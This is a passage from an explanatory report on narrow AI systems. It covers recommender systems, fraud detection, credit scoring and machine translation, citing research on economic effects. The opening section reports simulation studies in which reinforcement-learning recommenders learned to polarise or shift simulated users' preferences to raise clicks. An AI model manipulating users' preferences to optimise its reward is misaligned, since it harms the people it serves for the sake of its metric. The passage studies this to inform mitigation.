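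Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated what a manipulative strategy might look like. Their recommender shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Based on studies of social media, they assume that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more attached to their own.

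A Q-learning recommender learned to increase clicks by polarising left-wing and right-wing users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not change the centrist user's preferences, because no article it showed could polarise that user.

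Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences.

The strategy earned only about as much reward as a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The rule must also have polarised users slightly, by showing them some opposing articles at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. But the similar rewards also suggest that a company in this situation could forbid the manipulation and lose little reward.

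The cost was higher in another simulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, gave simulated users preferences that could drift toward what they expected to see, and made users with certain preferences more predictable. They then compared three recommenders:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by the user's original preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
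|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The last two columns show how much the user would have valued the same items with different preferences. Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but with items that the users would originally have found worthless. The third recommender mostly avoided this because its training also rewarded the measures in those two columns. This reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and left it below that of the recommender that maximises immediate engagement. Few companies would accept that voluntarily. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences.

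Recommenders can also change preferences without a long-term objective. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences, *p*, and an item, *q*, as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for the item is the dot product *p·q*, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. Each time the user sees the item, *p* moves by η(*p·q*)*q*, where η sets the speed of change, and then shrinks back to length 1. If η is 0.1, showing the item 20 times raises a liking of 0.2 to about 0.8.

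In this model, any recommender that keeps showing a user something they mildly like will eventually make them enthusiastic about it. It doesn't need to look ahead or even learn much. Dean and Morgenstern also show how to recommend items while keeping preferences nearly constant, provided the catalogue is varied enough and the recommender has or can estimate the user's original preferences.

### Evidence from real users

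Experiments with simulated users are not evidence about deployed systems. If researchers program users to become polarised when they see opposing views, a good enough recommender will probably discover this. Real users may react differently, and a real recommender has to learn from sparse, noisy data that obscure the effect of any one recommendation. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice.

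The live tests at YouTube, Pinterest and Kuaishou tracked what users did, which is only indirect evidence of what they came to prefer. Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in the diversity of RecoMind's recommendations, but users' tastes can change even when their feeds stay just as varied.

Recommendations sometimes change what people look for. In the Alibaba experiment, people who saw more furniture and groceries on the homepage also searched for them more. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues trained the ranker to help people engage with content outside their established interests, and the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content rose by 0.18%. Both results involve real users, but Alibaba's came from a simple popularity ranking and Pinterest's from a goal its engineers had chosen. Neither shows a recommender learning on its own to change people because doing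 so improved its score.

A more direct test would randomly assign users to a next-click ranker or a long-term one for several months, then show both groups the same selection of items. If the groups chose differently, the rankers must have had different effects on what people choose. Even this wouldn't establish tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, because their definition requires a comparison with a recommender trained on users whose preferences it can't affect. A company could only approximate that with simulated users.

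### How close these systems are to agents

Long-term recommenders have objectives, but most of them don't plan with a model of the world, as Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning requires:

| System | Horizon | Predicts how users will respond later | Looks ahead when recommending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click ranker | One response | No | No |
| YouTube, 2018 | Many recommendations | No | No |
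| Pinterest, later engagement | Session | Only the total | No |
| RecoMind | A few videos | In training | No |
| Kuaishou | Months | One step, in training | No |
| VK, not tested live | Session | Yes | Yes |

Only VK's system clearly fits the definition, and only within a music session. RecoMind is harder to classify. It makes no new plans once it is in use, but its training uses a model of users to find which recommendations bring later benefits, so one could say that the planning happens in advance and the deployed system carries out the results.

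The definition is less helpful for deciding whether a recommender manipulates people. The Q-learning recommender that polarised its simulated users seemed to follow a three-stage plan, but it had no explicit model of those users. It had only learned, by trial and error, which recommendation was worth most in each state. It therefore doesn't count as a planner, although it affects users in the same way a planner would.

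All these systems are much further from strategic awareness, which requires a model of what would happen if the system gained or lost power. Their states describe users and their viewing histories, and their actions are items in a catalogue or weights in a ranking formula. They have no way to represent the engineers who could turn them off. Influence over someone's tastes is a limited kind of power over them. VK's simulator might predict some effects of that influence, but only as more likes and longer listening.

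### Where commercial pressure leads

Recommendation is a partial counterexample to the objection that narrow systems leave little demand for agents. YouTube, Pinterest and Kuaishou already had working rankers, but they still paid engineers to optimize recommendations over a longer horizon because they wanted users to stay longer and come back more often. Other businesses that depend on repeat customers have the same motive.

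But the companies were paying for a longer-term objective, which doesn't require planning. Wang and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it was hard to deploy, and still improved both engagement and retention with an ordinary predictive model. Planning also takes more computation for each recommendation, and rankers have very little time. Cheaper computation would relax that limit. Whether companies would then pay for planning depends on how much it adds to a recommender that already has a long-term objective. A live trial could measure this by giving two recommenders the same objective and letting only one plan ahead.

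## Fraud detection and credit scoring

The value of fraud detection should be one of the easier ones to measure among narrow systems, because a stolen payment is a specific sum of money, while the benefit of a good recommendation to the person who gets it is hard to measure. But the best-known figures count the fraud that banks and governments stopped, which is little help in estimating what they would have lost with older tools. The evidence on lending is better because one large lender randomly assigned each application to a person or an algorithm.

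### Scoring a card payment

When someone pays by card, the shop's payment company sends the amount, the card number and some details of the shop through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The bank has a second or two to approve or refuse the payment, and the fraud model gets only milliseconds of that. This is enough because the bank has already trained the model on past payments and keeps up-to-date totals for each card, such as the amount spent in the last hour. When a payment arrives, the system looks up these totals, adds the details of the new payment and runs the model once.

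Gradient boosting, a common type of model, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts payments with a few yes-or-no questions, and each new tree is trained to correct the earlier trees' errors. Adding the outputs is equivalent to multiplying the odds of fraud. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds start at 1 to 999. If an unfamiliar device multiplies the odds by 8 and a new delivery address multiplies them by 5, they rise to 40 to 999, and the probability of fraud is still only about 4%.

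This is why even a good model raises so many false alarms. Suppose a bank handles one million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and its model catches 90% of the fraud while flagging only 0.5% of the good payments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,895 flagged payments, or 15%, are fraudulent. Accuracy, the share of payments classified correctly, is not useful for judging such a model. This model's accuracy is 99.5%, but a bank that approved every payment would reach 99.9% and stop no fraud.

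Fraud is rare, so a detection model has few examples to learn from. Those examples also arrive late, since many customers notice a theft only when they read their statement. If the bank refuses a payment and the customer never calls, the bank may not find out whether the refusal was right. Criminals also change their methods, so the model gets worse unless the bank keeps retraining it.

### Choosing the threshold

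A bank should decide how likely fraud must be before it blocks a payment by comparing the cost of a missed fraud with the cost of a false alarm. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, the average case of fraud with stolen card details, which mostly happens online, cost £132 in 2025. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank that much, and a false alarm costs £5 in staff time and lost business. If the probability of fraud is *p*, blocking the payment saves £132 × *p* on average and costs £5 × (1 − *p*). Blocking is worthwhile when *p* is above 5 ÷ (5 + 132), or 3.6%, so the bank should block even a payment that is 96% likely to be legitimate.

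Here is what three possible thresholds would cost over the same million payments:

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Good payments flagged | Cost if a false alarm costs £5 | Cost if a false alarm costs £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | £31,395 | £27,399 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.5% | £38,175 | £18,195 |
| Low | 95% | 2% | £106,500 | £26,580 |

Without a model, the fraud would cost £132,000. If each false alarm costs £5, the high threshold is the cheapest, even though it misses a fifth of the fraud, and the low threshold wastes most of the possible savings. If each false alarm costs £1, the medium threshold is best.

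Whether a bank should flag a payment also depends on the payment's size. If a false alarm costs £5, the bank should flag a £2,000 payment with a 1% chance of fraud, because the expected loss is £20. It should let through a £20 payment with a 10% chance of fraud, because the expected loss is only £2.

Banks can also reduce the harm from false alarms by sending the customer a one-time passcode to confirm a doubtful payment instead of refusing it. This lets them question many more payments. UK Finance says such checks have reduced the average loss per case, which was £300 in 2016 for fraud with stolen card details. Criminals get around the checks by tricking customers into giving away their passcodes.

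### Blocked, recovered and stolen

Visa helped block $40 billion of fraudulent activity in 2023, nearly twice as much as in 2022, according to company figures reported by the trade news outlet Finextra. The total counts attempts, so a thief who tries a stolen card for $1,000 at each of five shops could add $5,000 to it, even if the card had only $1,000 left and the bank's old rules would have refused all five payments. The increase could have come from better models at Visa or from more attempts by thieves.

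The US Treasury's best-known figure is more informative because it comes with a breakdown. The department announced that it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion of fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. Government Executive's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* lists the parts:

| How the Treasury saved the money | Amount |
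|---|---|
| Identifying and prioritising high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion |
| Recovering cheque fraud with machine learning | $1 billion |
| Risk-based screening | $500 million |
| More efficient payment scheduling | $180 million |

Only the $1 billion is explicitly tied to machine learning, although the Treasury may have used it for some of the rest. The total also includes honest mistakes, such as payments of the wrong amount. The Treasury had also extended its checks to new users, which would raise the total even if the technology had not changed.

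Even the $1 billion is a gross figure. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* gives the comparable amount for fiscal 2023, the first year of the new process, as $375 million. It also reports that cheque fraud had risen by 385% nationwide since the pandemic, so there was much more to recover. The Treasury already had ways to get money back, so some of the $1 billion would have been recovered without the new process. It also recovers this money from financial institutions, so if the thief has already withdrawn the cash, the recovery may only shift the loss to a bank.

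UK banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, meaning payments that the account holder did not approve. UK Finance puts this at 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud. Criminals still stole £1.28 billion, including £576 million through authorised fraud, in which they tricked victims into sending the money. The 70p figure excludes these payments. UK Finance credits the prevention to the industry's overall investment in technology and security, without attributing it to machine learning in particular, and interprets the 11% rise in prevented fraud as a sign of more attacks.

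A fall in prevented fraud doesn't necessarily mean that detection has got worse. BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%* reports that banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, down from the £870 million that UK Finance reported for the first half of 2025. But unauthorised losses also fell, and banks still stopped about 70% of attempted fraud, so the amount prevented probably fell because criminals attempted less.

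Two comparisons between 2016 and 2025 give a rough idea of how much British defences against card fraud have improved. Banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. At the 2016 rate, they would have lost about £150 million more in 2025. Losses also fell relative to card spending, from about 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. At the 2016 loss rate, the 2025 losses would have been about £280 million higher.

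Both estimates are far below the £1.33 billion of card fraud that banks prevented in 2025. They include improvements from every source, such as passcodes, so better models account for only part of them. But they leave out the value of the models that banks already used in 2016. If banks switched off their fraud models, losses would probably rise by far more than £280 million once thieves noticed.

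### Where the fraud goes

Thieves adapt, so some of the fraud that a defence stops reappears elsewhere. Losses from counterfeit copies of UK cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall to the spread of chip cards, which don't need AI. The criminals who still make copies typically use them in countries that haven't yet adopted chips.

Displacement makes a fraud model worth more to its owner than to the public. Suppose two similar banks each lose £10 million a year to fraud. One buys a model that cuts its losses to £4 million, but half of the £6 million in fraud it avoids moves to the other bank. The first bank gains £6 million, while the country gains only £3 million. The second bank now has an even stronger reason to buy a model. This helps explain why banks spend so heavily on fraud detection, and why adding up each bank's savings would overstate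 the total benefit.

The larger shift seems to be from stealing card details to deceiving people. In 2025, British losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%, to £703 million, while losses from authorised fraud rose by 19%. In the first half of 2026, unauthorised losses fell by another 2% and authorised losses rose by 22%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, said in UK Finance's announcement of the 2025 figures that criminals had moved from hacking systems to manipulating people.

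That is plausible, but the totals alone don't prove it. Authorised losses rose by £92 million in 2025, more than twice the £41 million fall in unauthorised losses, so something else may have driven much of the rise. UK Finance also counts a loss only when someone confirms the fraud, and victims can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was fake, so many of the 2025 cases began earlier.

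The pattern within authorised fraud is better evidence that defences influence what criminals do. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else, such as a fake invoice from a builder, from scams in which the victim really does intend to pay the criminal, for example for a non-existent investment:

| Type of authorised fraud | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
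| Redirected payments | £220 million | £139 million |
| Payments the victim meant to send to the criminal | £200 million | £437 million |

Banks can check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, which helps against redirected payments. The check doesn't help when a scammer has deceived the customer into paying and given them the correct account name. Investment scams often start with small payments that look normal because customers make them from their usual phones, so a scoring model has little to detect.

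Talking to a customer sometimes stops fraud that scoring doesn't. British bank and post office staff learn to recognise customers who may be acting under a criminal's influence and to call the police. UK Finance says this scheme prevented £58.8 million of theft in 2025. In one case, a couple who had already paid £16,000 for work on their gutters came back to their branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside. An AI agent might be able to question customers in this way at any hour, which would add to what scoring can do. But criminals can use agents too, and they won't wait for a safety review as a bank would. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, another seller of fraud detection, expect AI agents to be the next technology that lets criminals attack on a larger scale.

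Liability for fraud losses also affects who buys protection. British banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised fraud, so stopping it saves them money. For authorised fraud, rules that took effect in October 2024 require refunds in many cases, and victims got back 61% of their losses in 2025. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost because two-thirds of authorised fraud cases start online. But those cases account for only about a third of the money lost, and UK Finance represents banks, which would benefit from the change.

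### Predicting who will default

Credit scoring is a similar prediction problem, except that lenders wait years to learn the outcome. The usual target is whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within the next two years. The inputs, such as missed payments, amounts owed and the age of each account, come from the borrower's credit record. Default is much more common than card fraud, so false alarms are a smaller problem.

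A lender uses a cutoff to turn the prediction into a decision. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $4,000 on one that defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when 1,000 × (1 − *p*) = 4,000 × *p*, so it should lend when *p* is below 20%. It can raise the interest rate instead of refusing. If a repaid loan earned $1,500, the cutoff would rise to about 27%.

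The Fair Isaac Corporation introduced its first credit score in 1958 and the widely used FICO score in 1989. The counterfactual value of a machine-learning model therefore depends heavily on whether it replaces a loan officer's judgement or an older statistical score.

### An algorithm against loan officers

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared automated lending with human judgement. One of the ten largest US car lenders had introduced an automated system in 2013. Each application had an equal chance of going to the system or to a member of staff. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced 140,000 loans.

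Loans underwritten by people earned a profit of 26.4%, and those underwritten by the algorithm earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. The algorithm's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

But some of the lender's gain came from charging customers higher interest rates. Rates on the algorithm's loans were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, or about 0.29 points higher for similar borrowers and cars. Fewer defaults benefit the economy, but higher rates mostly move money from borrowers to the lender. The results are also averages per loan, while total profit depends on how many loans the lender would win from competitors with each method.

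The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on risky and complicated ones. One reason may be that people can't weigh many facts at once. Another seems to be that they try to win deals. The lender restricted risky loans above 125% of the car's value, or $25,000 for a $20,000 car. Staff approved many risky borrowers just below that limit, and at lower interest rates. Among loans just below the limit, the algorithm's were 8 percentage points less likely to have defaulted after three years and 7.5 points more profitable.

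So part of the 10.2% comes from taking the decision away from people with a reason to bend the rules, and a much simpler formula might have achieved that part. The experiment shows that automating these decisions was profitable for this lender, but it doesn't measure what machine learning adds to an ordinary credit score.

### A better credit score

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) tested a widely used commercial credit score. They used Experian credit bureau records for a random sample of a million American households to train a model that combines a neural network with gradient boosting. To keep the test fair, they trained the model on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later, for predictions between 2006 and 2016.

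The study measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who defaults is ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.86 and the new model 0.91, so the new model ranked about a third fewer of these pairs in the wrong order.

Lenders often sort people into five categories, from "deep subprime" to "super prime". The model put 41% of people in a different category from the one their score implied. Albanesi and Vamossy call these people misclassified, and what happened to them mostly bears that out. For example, 22% of those with a "near prime" score defaulted, so a lender with a 20% cutoff that went only by the category would refuse them all. But the model split this group into people with very different prospects:

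| Model's category for people with a near prime score | Share of the group | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 28% | 7% |
| Near prime | 30% | 18% |
| Subprime | 38% | 35% |

With the model, the lender could approve almost 60% of the group and refuse the rest. Lenders and borrowers benefit from this better prediction, though Albanesi and Vamossy don't estimate the benefit in dollars.

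No lender used the model to make these decisions, and the comparison may overstate its advantage. Commercial scores may have to satisfy constraints that the model didn't have, partly to make them easier to explain to customers. The sample also includes people who were already behind on their debts. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) point out, when discussing an earlier paper by Albanesi and Vamossy, that credit modellers normally leave out people already in default. Someone who has already defaulted is likely to stay in default, which makes the prediction easier. The model's advantage could be smaller or larger among people who are up to date on their debts, the group a lender would normally consider.

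### Unequal effects across groups

More accurate credit scoring can still harm some groups, because it lowers some people's scores as well as raising others'. In one of two studies summarised by Albanesi and Vamossy, Fuster and colleagues compared a machine-learning model of mortgage default with an older statistical method. Predictions improved for every group, but Black and white Hispanic borrowers lost ground relative to white and Asian borrowers. In the other study, Blattner and Nelson argued that better models do little for marginalised borrowers because the problem is in the data. A two-year credit history with one card, for example, contains little information for any model to use.

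Albanesi and Vamossy reached a more hopeful conclusion. Accuracy improved most for the groups that the commercial score served worst:

| Group | AUC of the commercial score | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Under 30 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Minority | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Everyone | 0.86 | 0.91 |

All three groups also moved up the ranking, by an average of 4.5, 2.3 and 1.0 percentiles respectively. The model puts less weight than the commercial score on length of credit history and recent credit applications, both of which count against young and poor borrowers.

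The result for minority borrowers is less secure than the other two. Credit records don't include race, so "minority" here means living in a postcode area where more than half the people are Black or Hispanic. Albanesi and Vamossy matched about 756,000 observations to mortgage data that do include race, and in that sample Black and Hispanic borrowers lost about one percentile relative to others. They think this is because a mortgage raises a person's commercial score more than it should, perhaps especially for minority borrowers. If so, their results may be compatible with those of Fuster and colleagues, who studied mortgages. Machine learning could help poor and young people without a mortgage while slightly lowering the standing of minority borrowers who have one.

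Khoei, in a paper on consumer credit, cites work by Howell and colleagues that found less discrimination in automated credit decisions than in those made by loan officers. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied a large automated mortgage system that had restricted some applicants because their data were poor. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, Rahman found that more people got mortgages after the system dropped the restrictions, with no noticeable rise in risk. The restrictions had apparently kept out people who could repay.

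Applying the same credit score cutoff to everyone can still create a gap between groups. Meursault and colleagues found that, under such a cutoff, people in lower-income areas who would go on to repay were about 6 percentage points less likely to count as creditworthy than similar people elsewhere. The scores were less accurate in those areas, so more good borrowers fell below the cutoff.

A lower cutoff for those areas can close most of the gap, but the lender then approves more people who will default. This costs the lender money and leaves some borrowers with debts they can't pay. Meursault and colleagues suggest introducing the separate cutoffs together with a more accurate model, so that the gain from the model helps cover the cost of the cutoffs. They leave open whether separate cutoffs would be legal, since US law generally forbids lenders from favouring a protected group and usually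 treats location as a stand-in for race.

### What loan officers add to an algorithm

The car-loan experiment made people and software compete, but many lenders combine them, and studying those lenders gives a better idea of what a scoring model leaves undone. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Loan officers made its decisions until 2020, and an AI system then made them alone until mid-2023. The lender brought officers back to work alongside the system after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which stopped the system from offsetting high risks with high rates. The company also wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, whose prospects are harder to judge from data.

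The AI system now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared the actual profit with the profit that the AI's recommended terms would have produced. Actual profit was higher on average, mainly because officers changed the size of the loan, but the difference varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent.

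Officers added more when they used information from outside the AI's data, such as whether the family would help with repayments or why the business had been in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day. They also did worse when they asked again for figures the AI had already analysed, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues treat as a sign of distrust in the algorithm.

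The estimate covers only approved loans, so it leaves out both the bad loans that officers rightly refused against the AI's advice and the good ones they wrongly refused. The profit under the AI's terms is also hypothetical, because nobody knows how the borrower would have behaved with a different loan. A field experiment by Costello and colleagues, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe, avoids the second problem by randomly giving half of a group of trade-credit lenders more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation. Those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others.

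In both studies, people improved on a narrow system that already worked well. In Zhejiang they did this partly by asking questions, which a scoring model can't do. An AI agent could hold the same interview, and it wouldn't get tired or know the borrower's family, although applicants might find it easier to mislead than a loan officer. In the Zhejiang study, each kind of extra information raised profit by roughly 0.2 to 0.5% of the amount lent, while personal ties, sales pressure, fatigue and distrust of the algorithm each lowered it by roughly 0.2 to 1.4%. These effects suggest that on a loan of 300,000 yuan, an agent could gain around 600 to 1,400 yuan from each kind of extra information, and it would also save half an hour of an officer's time.

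## Machine translation, trade and translators

Translators have fared worse than the loan officers in Zhejiang, who came back to work alongside an AI system and improved on its decisions. Machine translation does the central part of translators' job, and agencies now pay many of them lower rates to correct its output. But machine translation also lets people shop and read in languages they don't know, often when nobody would have hired a translator. Estimating its value requires separating this new translation from the work it takes away from translators.

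### From phrase tables to general models

Engineers made an early attempt at automatic translation on an IBM computer in 1954. According to the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, a critical report in 1966 led to cuts in research funding. The field recovered as computers improved and the web spread, and in 2006 Google Translate brought statistical translation to a mass audience.

A statistical translation system learns from sentences that people have already translated. It builds a phrase table, which lists possible translations of each phrase and their probabilities. A separate model scores how natural each result sounds in the target language. The system multiplies the two scores and picks the translation with the highest product. For example, the phrase table might give the Spanish search "ropa femenina" two translations, "clothes female" with a probability of 0.3 and "women's clothing"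 with a probability of 0.2. If the second model rates "women's clothing" as ten times more natural, the system picks it, because 0.2 × 10 is greater than 0.3 × 1.

Neural translation, which spread from about 2016, uses a neural network instead of a phrase table. The network turns the whole source sentence into lists of numbers, then generates the translation one word at a time. At each step it estimates the probability of every possible next word, given the source sentence and the words already generated. This context helps when the right word depends on something much earlier in the sentence.

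General language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, also write one word at a time, but their developers didn't build them specifically to translate. They learn to predict text of all kinds in many languages, and translate when a user asks. The user can also give context, such as that the text is a joke or a label for a small button.

None of these methods requires agentic planning, because even a system that compares many candidate sentences is only looking for a likely translation.

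### eBay's change of translator

In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own statistical system for some of its foreign customers. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, used this as a natural experiment. They focused on American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America rather than to Russia. eBay had introduced the system in Russia a few months earlier, but Russia then annexed Crimea, and the resulting sanctions could also have affected trade.

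The system translated only searches and item titles. When a customer typed a search in Spanish, the system translated it into English so that eBay could look for matching listings, then showed their titles in Spanish. The menus and other fixed parts of the site were already in Spanish.

To compare the two translators, eBay gave three language experts translations of the 500 most common searches. A majority of the experts accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations and 84.4% of Bing's. For "ropa femenina", the new system returned "women's clothing" and Bing returned "clothes female".

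The study therefore measures the gain from a moderately better translation system over the one customers already had. This is close to the counterfactual value of eBay's system, before subtracting its cost. The estimate excludes trade that Bing had already made possible, so machine translation as a whole probably contributed more.

Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu used difference-in-differences with two main comparison groups. One was American exports through eBay to countries that didn't get the new system. The other was all American exports, online and offline, to the same Latin American countries. The estimated increases in exports were:

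| Outcome | Comparison group | 6 months before and after | 12 months before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | eBay exports to other countries | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Dollar value | eBay exports to other countries | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| Dollar value | All US exports to the same countries | 11.8% | 13.3% |

(These are differences in logarithms, which the study reads as percentages. The exact equivalent of the 17.5% is about 19%.)

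If American sellers had few items to spare, extra sales to Mexico might have meant fewer sales to China, which would make the new system look better than it was in the first comparison. This is unlikely to affect the second comparison much, because eBay accounts for only about 1.4% of American exports of the kinds of product it sells. But in the second comparison, a general rise in online shopping could look like an effect of translation, while the first at least removes any rise that happened everywhere on eBay. The two comparisons gave similar results, which makes both problems less worrying.

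Something that affected only eBay in Latin America, such as an advertising campaign, could still have distorted both comparisons. The researchers checked for this by comparing new customer registrations in Latin America and elsewhere, and found no significant difference.

Average prices fell slightly, possibly because American sellers competed harder for the same buyers, so the number of items rose more than their dollar value. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu conclude that buyers gained more than sellers, at least at first.

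### Evidence that searching became easier

If better translation raised exports by making it easier to find and understand products, the increase should be larger where language had been a bigger obstacle. A particular model of phone is easy to identify in any language, but an antique needs a description. The results over the six-month window fit this explanation:

| Comparison | Larger increase | Smaller increase |
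|---|---|---|
| Type of product | Varied, such as antiques and clothing: 18.7% | Standardised, such as phones and books: 12.5% |
| Price | Under $10: 19.3% | $200 or more: 13.4% |
| Buyer's spending on eBay in the previous year | Under $2,500: 17.6% | $2,500 or more: 11.5% |

Price matters because the effort of understanding a listing is large relative to the value of a $5 item but small relative to that of a $500 one. Experienced buyers may know more English or already use other translation tools. The effect was also about 1.3 percentage points larger for each additional word in an item's title.

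These patterns are good evidence for the study's explanation. An advertising campaign could have raised sales, but there is no obvious reason it would have raised them more for items with long titles.

### From 17.5% to 10.9%

The headline estimate fell to 10.9% in the published version, *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (2019). Neither its abstract nor MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* explains the drop. The choice of outcome and comparison group could explain most of it, since estimates in the working paper were as low as 11.8%. The published figure is safer to use, and it is still large for a seven-percentage-point increase in the share of acceptable translations.

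Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the 10.9% increase was equivalent to making the world 26% smaller for the goods in the study. The working paper had put the equivalent reduction in distance at 37.3%, by dividing its 13.1% increase in revenue by 0.351. The 0.351 came from an earlier finding that a 10% reduction in distance raises trade revenue on eBay by 3.51%. The 26% seems to come from the same relationship with compounding, because (1 − 0.26)^(−0.351) is about 1.11.

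This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it would in ordinary trade, where distance matters more. Trade in general is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a 10.9% increase would be like making the world about 10% smaller.

The increase in trade also doesn't measure the increase in value. Suppose a shopper in Lima finds an American coat for $60 and would otherwise have bought a similar one locally for $65. Exports rise by $60, but the shopper gains only $5, and the local shop loses a sale. The gain is larger when the shopper finds something no local shop sells, which may happen often with antiques and collectibles.

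### Beyond an online marketplace

Brynjolfsson warned against generalising from eBay, where few other changes had to happen before better translation could increase trade. The effect also depends on what is being traded. A buyer loses little if the title of a $10 item is badly translated, but better title translation would do little for a company ordering industrial machinery, which needs a reliable contract and often engineers who can talk to each other. However, eBay's improvement was small, and a country going from no translation to good translation could gain more.

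Some evidence from outside eBay comes from *Breaking the Language Barriers*, which examines how American financial analysts' forecasts changed as Google Translate became available for more languages. Forecasts became more accurate for companies that did a lot of business in countries where people spoke those languages, especially when the analyst had limited language skills or worked for a brokerage with few resources. Analysts also asked more questions about foreign business on calls with company managers. Here the technology helped skilled workers do more, and probably replaced few translators.

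Frey expects better translation to help small businesses in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka sell services abroad. That is plausible, since a consultant or designer has to communicate far more than someone selling a used camera. But the eBay study covers physical goods, so it doesn't show how large the gain for services would be.

### Translators' jobs

In 2025 the economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey published a study of how Google Translate affected translators in 695 local labour markets in the United States. They compared areas by how much people used it after Google released it as an app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where use was higher. According to a summary on the note-sharing site Coconote, growth in translator jobs was about 0.7 percentage points lower for each 1% increase in use.

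Frey estimates that this added up to about 28,000 fewer new jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than would otherwise have appeared. Slator, a language-industry news outlet, reports an official estimate of 78,300 such jobs in 2023. If the two figures are comparable, employment was about a quarter lower than it would have been without the technology.

Simply comparing places could mislead, because a city with many recent immigrants may have both a lot of Google Translate use and a lot of work for interpreters, which would hide some of the harm to translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrument, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but has no other effect on translators' jobs. Any link between the instrument and employment should then come from Google Translate. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there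 shouldn't be one. Both methods supported the main result, although nobody can fully prove that an instrument has no other effect.

Gabriel Fairman, who founded a translation software company, objects that the study relies on searches for Google Translate, which don't show how companies buy translation. A large company might use a translation agency that has its own software, and its staff might never search for Google Translate. Gomes reports Fairman's argument in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, a post on the blog of Fairman's company.

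The objection has some merit, but it doesn't mean the estimate is too high. If a company in Ohio stops hiring a freelancer in Florida, the comparison counts the lost job in Florida even though the change happened in Ohio. This would tend to make the effect look smaller than it is. The problem is smaller for interpreters in hospitals and courts, who usually work near the people they serve.

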